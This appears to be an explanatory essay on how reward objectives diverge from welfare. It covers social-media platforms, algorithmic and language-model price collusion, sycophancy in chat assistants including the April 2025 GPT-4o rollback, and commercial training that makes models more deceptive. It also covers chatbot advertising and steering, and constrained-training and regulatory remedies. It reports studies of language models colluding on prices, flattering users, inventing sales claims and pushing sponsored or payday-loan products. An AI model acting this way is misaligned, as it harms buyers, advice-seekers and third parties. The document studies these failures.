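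Ordinary estimates of consumer benefit include only the $55, because they measure how much worse off someone would be without the product while other people keep using it. The estimate would be the same if using TikTok were worth $55 and going without it were worth zero. For most products, going without is worth about zero, because other people's use does no harm to those who go without. Bursztyn and colleagues included a maps app for comparison, and only 5% of students said they would prefer a world without it. But for a social platform, the usual method can produce a large estimated benefit even when the average user would be better off if the platform disappeared. If the very large estimates of platforms' benefit to American consumers come from this method, they don't show whether those consumers are glad that the platforms exist.

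The trap also lets a company raise its reward by hurting people who stay away. If a platform made not using it $10 worse, its average user would demand $65 to quit. Use would probably rise, and so would the standard estimate of consumer benefit, but nobody would be better off. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that people without accounts can't see comments on TikTok videos or full threads on X. They suspect that feeds and notifications may also favour whatever people would most fear missing. Among students who used Instagram but wished it gone, 76% gave the fear of missing out as their main reason for staying, compared with 40% of the equivalent group for TikTok.

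This problem is separate from weak self-control. A student in the trap may be making the best choice available, and a personal time limit would only leave that student out. A change that many people make together could help, such as phone-free hours on a campus or quieter default notification settings. A charge on use could also help in principle, though it would hurt people who like the platform.

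There are reasons to be careful with the numbers. College students may care more than older people about what their friends are doing, and the experiment covered only four weeks. The Instagram result is fairly weak, since fewer than half of its users (46%) put a negative value on it. For TikTok, 60% of users would have paid something for a collective break, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it, perhaps because many wanted a month off rather than a permanent end. Some of the researchers also founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

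Cooper and Arnao, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, blame weak competition between platforms for feeds designed for engagement at the expense of users' experience. Their possible responses include antitrust enforcement and rules that let people communicate across platforms. Bursztyn and colleagues are less sure that more competition would help, because several smaller platforms could each create a fear of missing out. TikTok's arrival gives some support to their doubts, because Cooper and Arnao acknowledge that it brought new designs to the market but kept the focus on engagement.

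### Prices that programs learn

Competition also normally protects buyers from high prices. A pricing program's reward is usually the seller's revenue or profit, which does not include buyers' losses from higher prices. Suppose a price rises from 10 to 12, and 90 of 100 customers still buy. Those 90 pay the seller 180 more in total. With equal welfare weights, this transfer cancels out, and the loss to society comes from the ten lost sales. A planner who gives customers more weight than shareholders would count part of the 180 as a loss too.

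In this research, the competitive price is the one at which no seller could earn more today by changing only its own price. For identical goods, it is close to the cost of supplying them. Sellers can stay above it if each expects a price cut to start a price war. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a week at a high price and 5 at the competitive price, and a seller that undercuts the other earns 16 for one week. If the rival responds by cutting to the competitive price for the next two weeks, the undercutter earns 26 over the three weeks instead of 30. Antitrust law typically targets explicit agreements, so it is hard to apply to sellers who keep prices high this way without one.

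Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs can get there by trial and error. They used a method called Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each entry $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run profit the program expects from charging price $a$ in situation $s$, where the situation is the prices that all sellers charged recently. After each round, it updates the entry it has just used:

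$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\Big[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ is the new situation, $\delta$ is how much future profit counts, and $\alpha$ is how fast the program revises its estimates. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes it tries one at random. The last term makes high prices possible. If the rival also charges little after the program undercuts it, future profits are low, and the estimate for undercutting falls.

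When Calvano and colleagues set such programs against each other, prices usually settled well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. If one program cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to the old price. Nobody had told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through prices. The effect was weaker with three or four sellers but still substantial. In *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, Schildknecht (2026) repeated the work with new code and found profits 70 to 90% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

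The main objection is that real sellers could not learn to collude this way. Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, and even 100,000 hourly price changes would take more than eleven years. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, add that the sellers must use the same program with the same settings and start at the same time, although a seller could earn more by switching to another pricing rule. They argue that so much coordination would itself suggest a cartel agreement, and that competition agencies have little reason yet to worry about programs that nobody has designed to collude.

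### Language models as sellers

Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, don't need that long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. They instructed each copy to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation or price wars. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. An August 2026 version of the paper reports the same result with the newer GPT-5.2.

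Small changes in the models' instructions had a large effect on prices. One version repeated that the model should not undermine profitability, and profits came close to the monopoly level. Another mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. Models given the first version wrote more often in their plans about avoiding price wars, which may explain the difference. When the researchers inserted a sentence about avoiding price wars into a model's plans and reran the simulation from that point, the model set higher prices.

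These experiments mostly used two similar sellers, but real markets are more varied. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using the open language model DeepSeek-R1. A patient seller here is one instructed to maximise long-term profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
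| One with more data on past prices, one with less | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| Two patient, with models of different sizes | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

Most differences between sellers brought prices down, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. More sellers helped only once there were at least four. Keppo and colleagues also cite Assad and co-authors' study of actual prices, which found that pricing algorithms raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted them. That fits the idea that similar sellers are the danger, as does *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026), a theoretical model of how two sellers can end up colluding when they delegate pricing to the same language model.

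The learning rule also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest seller takes the whole market, so undercutting is especially tempting. They paired seven standard learning rules in every combination, and after ten million rounds 25 of the 28 pairings had settled near the competitive price. But when both sellers used UCB, a common rule that favours prices it has seldom tried, prices stayed close to the highest allowed.

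When language models set prices in the same market, the result depended on the set-up. Models that were given the full record of both sellers' prices and chose a price every round kept prices high. Prices moved towards the competitive level when both models were given only a summary of past results and, every 25 rounds, chose a range of prices with a probability for each.

This evidence makes the often-repeated warnings about automatic cartels look too simple, but it does not show that the problem will solve itself. Programs that learned only from their own profits or by reinforcement learning needed a median of 600,000 rounds to reach competitive prices, so the objection about timescales applies to reassuring results too. Language models are also already setting some real prices. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted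 pricing tools based on generative AI.

### Rules for pricing programs

Existing law can apply to sellers who pool private information through shared software. On 29 July 2026, a US appeals court found it plausible that Atlantic City casino hotels had broken antitrust law by using a program called Rainmaker. *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports that the program allegedly combined the hotels' private data on prices and occupancy, and that the hotels followed its recommendations about 90% of the time. The ruling does not settle what should happen when separate programs learn to set high prices from public information alone.

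Keppo and colleagues see a case for enforcement against data-sharing and for policies that keep pricing algorithms diverse. They also want regulators who review mergers to check whether a deal would make firms' pricing objectives more alike. There is better evidence for restricting private data than for restricting posted prices. In Bichler and colleagues' markets, pairs of standard programs that used the rival's price reached the competitive price within 10,000 rounds, far sooner than programs that learned only from their own results. Hiding posted prices might therefore make it harder for language models to keep prices high, but it might also make simpler programs slower to reach competitive prices.

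Diversity among pricing systems does not reliably prevent high prices either. When Bichler and colleagues paired language models with different set-ups, one sometimes held a high price while the other priced just below it, and both prices stayed above cost.

Regulating the instructions looks difficult, since neither version that Fish and colleagues tested would alarm anyone who read it. But Keppo and colleagues found that models respond to explicit instructions to avoid collusion, so requiring such instructions might be a simple first step. Sellers could still be responsible for the result. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official, Daniel Glad: "'The model did it' is not compliance." To predict what a program will do, however, a seller or regulator has to look beyond the model and its instructions. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest testing the program with the price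 history and update schedule it will have in use, and against the kinds of rivals it will face.

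## Chat assistants rewarded for approval or sales

The language models in the pricing experiments got their goal from a written instruction. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT also follow instructions, but much of their behaviour comes from training. Developers score a model's answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Part of the score usually depends on whether people like the answers, and people tend to like being told they are right as well as getting good answers.

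### How approval becomes a reward

Developers start with a base model that has learned to predict the next word across a huge amount of text. They train it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers many questions and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely.

Nobody can read and score millions of answers, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's ratings. Raters (or sometimes another language model) compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The reward model gives the answers scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, and developers adjust it until its scores fit the raters' choices, typically using this formula:

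$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If raters prefer answer A to answer B three times out of four, A's score should be about 1.1 higher than B's. Training then raises this predicted rating for the assistant's answers, including answers that no person has read.

A rating records which answer someone preferred when they read it, and that may not be the one that would help them most. A rater who can't check a fact may choose the more confident answer. Someone who asks whether to send an angry email may like being told yes but a week later regret sending it, and the colleague who receives the email never rates the answer.

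Training can also magnify a slight preference. Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over an otherwise equal one 55% of the time. Its score is then only 0.2 higher, but a model that maximises the score will flatter every time. Developers often limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, partly to prevent this.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, too ready to flatter users and agree with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

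OpenAI's reward is a weighted objective that includes whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

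Suppose, for example, that the main reward signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 5 and 9. If the user ratings have 20% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If they have 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. Two changes that each move 20% of the weight to user ratings could therefore pass when tested separately but produce an assistant that flatters users when combined.

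User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The company had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, which it now says was the wrong decision.

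OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and hold back a model that behaved badly even if users in a trial liked it.

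This is the company's own early assessment, not a controlled experiment, so it is uncertain how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### What flattery does to people who ask for advice

Other assistants flattered people too. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 11,587 personal questions and statements. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 of these cases, members of an online forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The tests ran between March and August 2025 (Cheng and colleagues, 2025 preprint), so the results don't show how much newer models flatter people. The GPT-4o version tested dated from November 2024, so the model was already flattering people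 before the April update.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being in a dispute in which forum members had judged them wrong. They read a reply that either took their side or criticised them. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with an assistant over eight rounds of chat.

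After the live chat, people who talked to the flattering assistant rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where belief in being right rose by 43% to 62% and willingness to make amends fell by 21% to 28%.

Participants still preferred the flattering assistant. In the live chat, they rated its answers 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher. In one of the imagined disputes, people trusted a reply less if they believed it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

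Some of the harm is an externality, because it falls on the other person in the dispute. When participants wrote to that person, 75% of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary flattery. In the live chat, the researchers instructed the critical assistant to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People might have been more willing to return to a balanced adviser, which would have narrowed the gap with the flattering assistant. Also, nobody else judged the real conflicts, so some of the people who became more confident that they were right may have been right.

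### Training for sales, votes and attention

Companies could also train models directly on commercial results. El and Zou (2025) simulated this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, who chose one message from each pair, and the researchers trained the models on the chosen messages. In the version shown here, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages against the source material for deception.

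| Setting | Model | Gain in win rate, in points | Deceptive messages before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% | +40% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% | +14% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% | +27% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% | +26% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% | +189% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% | −29% |

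The gain is how far above 50% the trained model scored in contests against its untrained version. In five of the six cases, the trained model was more persuasive and more deceptive, despite instructions to stay truthful. For example, one sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. The simulated audience saw only the messages, so it had no easy way to penalize an invented detail.

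The relative changes make the problem look larger than it was. The 189% increase in disinformation amounts to about three more deceptive posts in every hundred. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from versions of Llama trained in different ways. When El and Zou repeated the work with an audience described by age, income and similar facts, misleading sales claims still rose, by 18% on average, but election disinformation did not.

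The gain in persuasion, at least, carried over to human judges, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. The researchers point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications, so training on their feedback might be less harmful. Training on returns and repeat purchases as well as first sales might also make a seller's model more honest.

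### An adviser that prefers one answer

An adviser can harm people without lying to them. In *Steering the Herd*, Arghal, He and colleagues (2025) simulated buyers who decide one after another whether to buy a new car, which is either good or bad. Each buyer sees what earlier buyers did and gets a message about the car. The adviser doesn't know whether the car is good and can't falsify or cherry-pick the evidence. It can only pay to change a message's precision, meaning how likely the message is to be right, and the buyers know the precision. An altruistic adviser tries to get buyers to choose correctly, while a biased one tries to get them to buy.

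Suppose buyers think there is a 70% chance the car is good. If the next buyer gets bad news from a message that is right 80% of the time, that estimate falls to 37% and the buyer doesn't buy. If the message is right only 65% of the time, the estimate falls to 56% and the buyer still buys. Later buyers learn nothing from this purchase, because it would have happened whatever the message was. The next buyer is then in the same position, so a biased adviser can keep a bad car selling by keeping its messages vague.

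In the experiment, language models played the adviser and the buyers, and the car was bad. The biased adviser lowered social welfare by 40% to 50% compared with leaving the messages unchanged. A buyer loses 1 for a wrong choice and nothing for a correct one, so this means buyers' expected losses grew by 40% to 50%. The mathematically best strategy for a biased adviser lowered welfare by a similar amount, and the language model's choices were usually close to that strategy.

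These percentages come from a model and are not estimates for a real market. Arghal and colleagues had no data from human buyers. If the car had been good, the biased adviser's goal would have matched the buyers' interests. An altruistic adviser always raises welfare in the model. Real buyers could look for reviews elsewhere, but a real assistant could know more than its users and choose which facts to mention, which would give a biased assistant more power.

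### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October more than 100,000 advertisers had used ChatGPT ads, and that the company was extending them to 89 countries. Osmundson's (2026) *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* reports that a custom language model works out over several messages what the user is looking for, and runs the auctions for ad space.

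OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that ads are clearly labelled and separate from the answers, and that they do not influence them. It also states that OpenAI optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) suggests that this separation matters a great deal. In its experiment, 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search page or one of five chat models, with a random fifth of the books promoted.

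| How the researchers promoted the books | Participants who chose a promoted book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, promoted books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, promoted books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

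Accuracy here is the average of participants' scores. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed no bias.

Showing promoted books first had a small effect at most, but persuasion in the conversation had a very large one, and labels did little to reduce it. A separate ad below an answer therefore probably sways people much less than an answer influenced by a sponsor. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which let people who click on an ad chat with an agent sponsored by a business. If these agents try to persuade, they may work more like the persuasive chat with labels, although people who click on an ad have already shown some interest.

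It is less clear that persuasion left the book buyers worse off. They were about as likely as other participants to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After learning about the promotion, about 5 percentage points fewer wanted to keep it. The researchers chose the promoted books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the others.

The harm is easier to see when the sponsored option costs more. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their instructions mentioned the sponsorship. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with ten open models, which chose the expensive flight 46.9% of the time. In another test, the models had instructions to promote payday lenders, and the user described being in financial distress. GPT-3.5 Turbo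 and GPT-4o promoted such loans in all 200 trials. A planner who gives extra weight to poor people's welfare would count that harm heavily.

Maier and colleagues also found that when the user asked for a neutral comparison table first, the ten open models recommended the sponsored flight only 1.0% of the time. But this simple defence requires people to think of asking, and in the book experiment only 22% of those the chatbot openly tried to persuade reported noticing any bias.

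In all these experiments, researchers told the models about sponsors or asked them to promote something. The results show what an assistant could do for an advertiser, and do not contradict OpenAI's statement that ads do not affect its answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports no publicly documented system that openly auctions places inside the text of an answer.

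### The companies' replies

Anthropic says its assistant Claude will stay free of ads and product placements. OpenAI replies that advertising pays for wider access to ChatGPT. That access benefits people who can't afford a subscription, but they also see the ads, while users of the more expensive plans don't. Users of the free plan can opt out of ads in exchange for fewer messages.

OpenAI's advertising principles also include the statement "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The blogger Reece (2026), who quotes it, doubts that a company can easily keep to such a policy once it makes money from ads. The GPT-4o update gives this doubt some support, because it shows that a measure can change an assistant's behaviour in ways nobody intended. If a company used return visits or advertising revenue to choose between two versions of a model, it could end up with the more commercial one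 even if no advertiser directly influenced an answer.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that ads had had no impact on its measures of consumer trust. This is weak evidence that the answers haven't changed, because people in the book experiment were more satisfied with the chatbots than with the search page, even when the chatbots were steering them.

OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction fits the broader commercial argument that people won't keep using or paying for an assistant unless it is really useful to them. The quick withdrawal of the GPT-4o update suggests that wider use can expose a problem that a small trial misses. However, participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the flattering assistant more and were more willing to use it again, although they answered straight after the conversation, before they could find out how the advice had worked out. In the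 two-selves model, too, people keep coming back to a feed that does them almost no good. The commercial argument is probably strongest for tasks such as programming, where a bad answer soon causes visible trouble. It is weaker for advice about a quarrel, because a user who never apologises may never learn what an apology would have achieved.

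## What a floor on welfare or a limit on risk does to a system

Where commercial interest does not bring a system's reward into line with its users' welfare, a regulator can leave the reward alone and restrict how the company pursues it. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy*, write such restrictions as constraints on a system's choices. Their examples include a cap on the financial risk an insurer may take and a cap on how many posts a platform may block. The company's problem becomes

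$$\max_h\ \mathbb{E}[r(h)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad W(h)\ge f \quad\text{or}\quad R(h)\le d.$$

Here $h$ is any version of the system the company could build, $r$ is its reward, $W$ is social welfare and $R$ is a measure of risk. The regulator sets the floor $f$ or the limit $d$, and the company chooses everything else. We assume for now that the regulator can check whether the company complies.

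### A feed with two kinds of item

Suppose a feed has two kinds of item. Each item of the first kind earns the company 3 and lowers welfare by 1. Each item of the second kind earns 1 and raises welfare by 2. A system that maximises revenue shows only the first kind, so the average change in welfare is −1 per item.

Now suppose the regulator requires average welfare of at least 0.5. If a share $s$ of the items are of the first kind, then

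$$\text{revenue} = 3s + (1-s) = 1+2s, \qquad \text{welfare} = -s + 2(1-s) = 2-3s.$$

Welfare reaches 0.5 only if $s$ is at most one half. Revenue rises with $s$, so the company sets $s$ to one half and shows equal numbers of each. Its revenue falls from 3 to 2. Welfare rises from −1 to 0.5, and the company has no reason to exceed that floor because doing so would lower its revenue further.

The shadow price of a constraint is how much reward the company loses when the regulator tightens it by one unit. To raise welfare by one unit, this feed has to replace a third of its items, and each replacement costs 2 in revenue, so the shadow price is 2/3. The floor of 0.5 is too low if society values another unit of welfare at more than 2/3 of a unit of revenue. A floor of −1 has a shadow price of zero, because the company would meet it anyway.

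The shadow price depends on what the company can offer. Suppose it develops a third kind of item that earns 2.5 and raises welfare by 1. It can now meet the floor by showing one item of the first kind for every three of the new kind, which earns 2.625 instead of 2. An unregulated company would never show the new kind, since it earns less than the first. A floor therefore gives companies a reason to look for content that is good for users and nearly as profitable.

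The company could meet a floor on average welfare by giving every user an even mix, or by showing half its users only the first kind of item and the other half only the second. Revenue is 2 in both cases, but in the second, half the users have a welfare of −1. To prevent this, the regulator could set a floor for each group of users or use unequal welfare weights.

### A charge instead of a floor

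The regulator could also charge the company for harm. Suppose it charges 2/3 for each unit by which an item's welfare falls short of 2, the most that either of the original two kinds provides. An item of the first kind falls short by 3, so the company pays 2 and keeps 1. An item of the second kind incurs no charge and also earns 1, so the company is indifferent between the two kinds. With a slightly lower charge it would show only the first kind, and with a slightly higher one only the second, so no charge reliably produces the even mix.

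This makes charges risky when the regulator does not know what the company earns. Suppose the first kind of item is equally likely to earn the company 2.5 or 3.5, and the regulator must choose a policy before learning which.

| Policy | If the first kind earns 2.5 | If it earns 3.5 | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge of 2/3 | Welfare 2, revenue 1 | Welfare −1, revenue 3.5 | Welfare 0.5, revenue 2.25 |
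| Floor of 0.5 | Welfare 0.5, revenue 1.75 | Welfare 0.5, revenue 2.25 | Welfare 0.5, revenue 2 |

Revenue is measured before the company pays the charge. Both policies give the same average welfare, but the company gives up less revenue under the charge because it avoids harm only when doing so costs it little. The charge is therefore better if every unit of welfare matters equally, but the floor is better if a fall to −1 does much more damage than a rise to 2 does good, because the floor guarantees 0.5 whatever the company earns.

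Martin Weitzman analysed this choice in 1974. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) summarises his finding that limits on quantities work better than prices when marginal costs are flat compared with how fast the damage grows as harm increases, because a small error in the price then causes a large change in behaviour. In the feed, the marginal cost of welfare is constant at 2/3, so a small error in the charge switches the whole feed from one kind of item to the other.

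### Limits on risk

Welfare in the feed is an average, but some systems cause little harm on most days and a great deal on a few. A regulator can limit the average loss, the chance of a large loss, or the average loss in the worst cases. Economists call the last of these conditional value at risk, or CVaR. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), a paper on training systems under safety limits, defines it for the worst share $\epsilon$ of cases as

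$$\text{CVaR}_\epsilon = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\int_{1-\epsilon}^{1} F^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau,$$

where $F^{-1}(\tau)$ is the loss that a share $\tau$ of cases do not exceed. The formula lines up all possible losses from smallest to largest and averages the top end.

Compare a certain loss of 1 with a 1% chance of losing 100.

| Measure of risk | Certain loss of 1 | 1% chance of losing 100 |
|---|---|---|
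| Average loss | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of losing more than 50 | 0% | 1% |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of cases | 1 | 20 |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of cases | 1 | 100 |

A limit of 1 on the average loss permits both the gamble and the certain loss. A rule that allows at most a 1% chance of losing more than 50 also permits both, and it would still permit the gamble if the possible loss were a million. A limit of 10 on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases permits only the certain loss, because in those cases the gamble loses 100 one time in five and nothing otherwise, an average of 20.

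The average is a reasonable measure when losses are small, frequent and independent of one another. If an online shop takes this gamble separately on each of a million orders, its total loss will be very close to a million. But the average can be very misleading when the same fault affects everyone at once, as could happen if thousands of companies rely on one language model.

The choice also affects equity. If 100 people use a system, the table could equally describe a loss of 1 for each of them and a loss of 100 for one of them. A limit on the worst cases protects the person who loses 100. As the share $\epsilon$ shrinks, the limit approaches Rawls's focus on the worst-off.

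### How training enforces a limit

In constrained reinforcement learning, developers build the limit into the training of the system. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a recent example with a language model. The researchers trained Pythia-70m, a very small model, while one scoring model rated its answers for helpfulness and another for harmfulness. The aim was to make the answers as helpful as possible while keeping the average harm score below a threshold $d$. This is equivalent to maximising

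$$\mathbb{E}[\text{helpfulness}] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{harm}]-d\big),$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ works like a charge on harm. The developers do not need to know the right charge in advance, because training adjusts it. The model answers a batch of questions, and the program compares the average harm score with $d$. If the average is too high, $\lambda$ rises and the next update gives harm more weight. In the usual version of the method, $\lambda$ falls again when harm is below the limit.

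In the two-item feed, suppose $\lambda$ starts at zero and changes after each round by a tenth of the gap between welfare and the floor of 0.5. At first the system shows only the first kind of item. Welfare is 1.5 below the floor, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.15 a round and reaches 0.75 after five rounds. This is above the shadow price of 2/3, so the system switches entirely to the second kind. Welfare is now 1.5 above the floor, so $\lambda$ drops back to 0.60 and the system returns to the first kind. It then keeps alternating. Averaged over many rounds, the feed is an even mix, but each round shows only one kind, and a company that stopped training at the wrong moment would release a feed with welfare of −1. Real models usually change more gradually, but developers still need to test the final version, because a system that meets a limit on average during training may not meet it once training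 ends.

A developer can also apply the multiplier after training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) tested this with Llama and Qwen models. Each model wrote several answers to a question, and a program picked the one with the highest helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times harm. Average harm exceeded the limit when $\lambda$ was too low, and when it was too high, the answers met the limit but were less helpful than they could have been. The paper's method finds the value in between, which is the shadow price of the harm limit. A developer can change the limit without retraining the model, but the protection disappears if someone uses the model without the selection step.

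In both cases, the limit applies to another model's harm score, which can be wrong in the same ways as a prediction of people's ratings. For example, a harm model that does not recognise flattery as harmful would have given OpenAI no warning about the GPT-4o update. The limit also applies only to the average score, so an assistant that gives a catastrophic answer once in a million conversations could easily meet it.

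*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting the whole distribution of harm to address the second problem. The method compares the new model with a reference model and requires that, for any level of harm, the new model is no more likely to exceed it. Neither option in the earlier comparison would pass this test against the other, because the gamble is more likely to lose over 50 and the certain option is more likely to lose over 0.5. The standard is demanding, but it depends on the reference model. If that model sometimes gives catastrophic answers, the new one can give them just as often and still pass.

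Another approach is to train on the worst cases directly. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method by Chaudhary and co-authors that maximises the average reward of the worst fraction of a model's answers instead of all of them. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) explains that simple sampling is inefficient here because it throws away every answer outside the worst group. To learn from 100 answers in the worst 1%, a developer has to generate about 10,000. That paper's method deliberately samples bad answers more often, so that the model gets more training on rare failures. Some method of this kind seems necessary for very rare harms, because ordinary training may never produce an example.

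### Which firm to regulate

One company runs the feed, but many AI products involve at least two. One firm trains a general model, and another adapts it for a particular use, such as tutoring. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a safety floor on only the second firm can make the product less safe than having no floor.

In the simplest version of their model, the upstream firm first raises the product's safety from zero to $a$. The downstream firm then raises it from $a$ to $b$, or leaves the market, in which case both get nothing. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Customers pay for safety, so suppose the product earns $2b$ and the firms have agreed to split this equally. Their payoffs are

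$$U_{\text{up}} = b - a^2, \qquad U_{\text{down}} = b - (b-a)^2.$$

The downstream firm moves last, so we solve for its choice first. An extra unit of safety earns it 1 and costs it $2(b-a)$, so it stops after adding 0.5. The upstream firm can predict this, so its payoff is $a+0.5-a^2$, which is highest at $a=0.5$. The final safety level is 1.0, and each firm earns $1-0.25=0.75$.

Now suppose a regulator requires the downstream firm's product to have safety of at least 0.9. The product already exceeds this floor, but the requirement lowers its safety to 0.9. If the upstream firm invests nothing, the downstream firm will provide all 0.9 itself, because it earns 0.9 and spends $0.9^2=0.81$, and the remaining 0.09 is better than leaving the market. The upstream firm then earns 0.9 without spending anything, more than the 0.75 it earned before, so it stops investing. Without the floor, it would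 not gain by doing this, because the downstream firm would add only 0.5 and the upstream firm would earn only 0.5.

Any floor between 0.75 and 1.0 has this effect. With a floor below 0.75, the upstream firm does better by investing as before. A floor above 1.0 raises safety, but if it covers only the downstream firm, it may leave that firm with no profit. At 1.2, for example, the upstream firm invests about 0.10, just enough to keep the downstream firm from leaving, and takes all the profit.

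| Floors | Upstream investment | Final safety | Upstream payoff | Downstream payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 downstream | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1.2 downstream | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 upstream | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 upstream, 1.2 downstream | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

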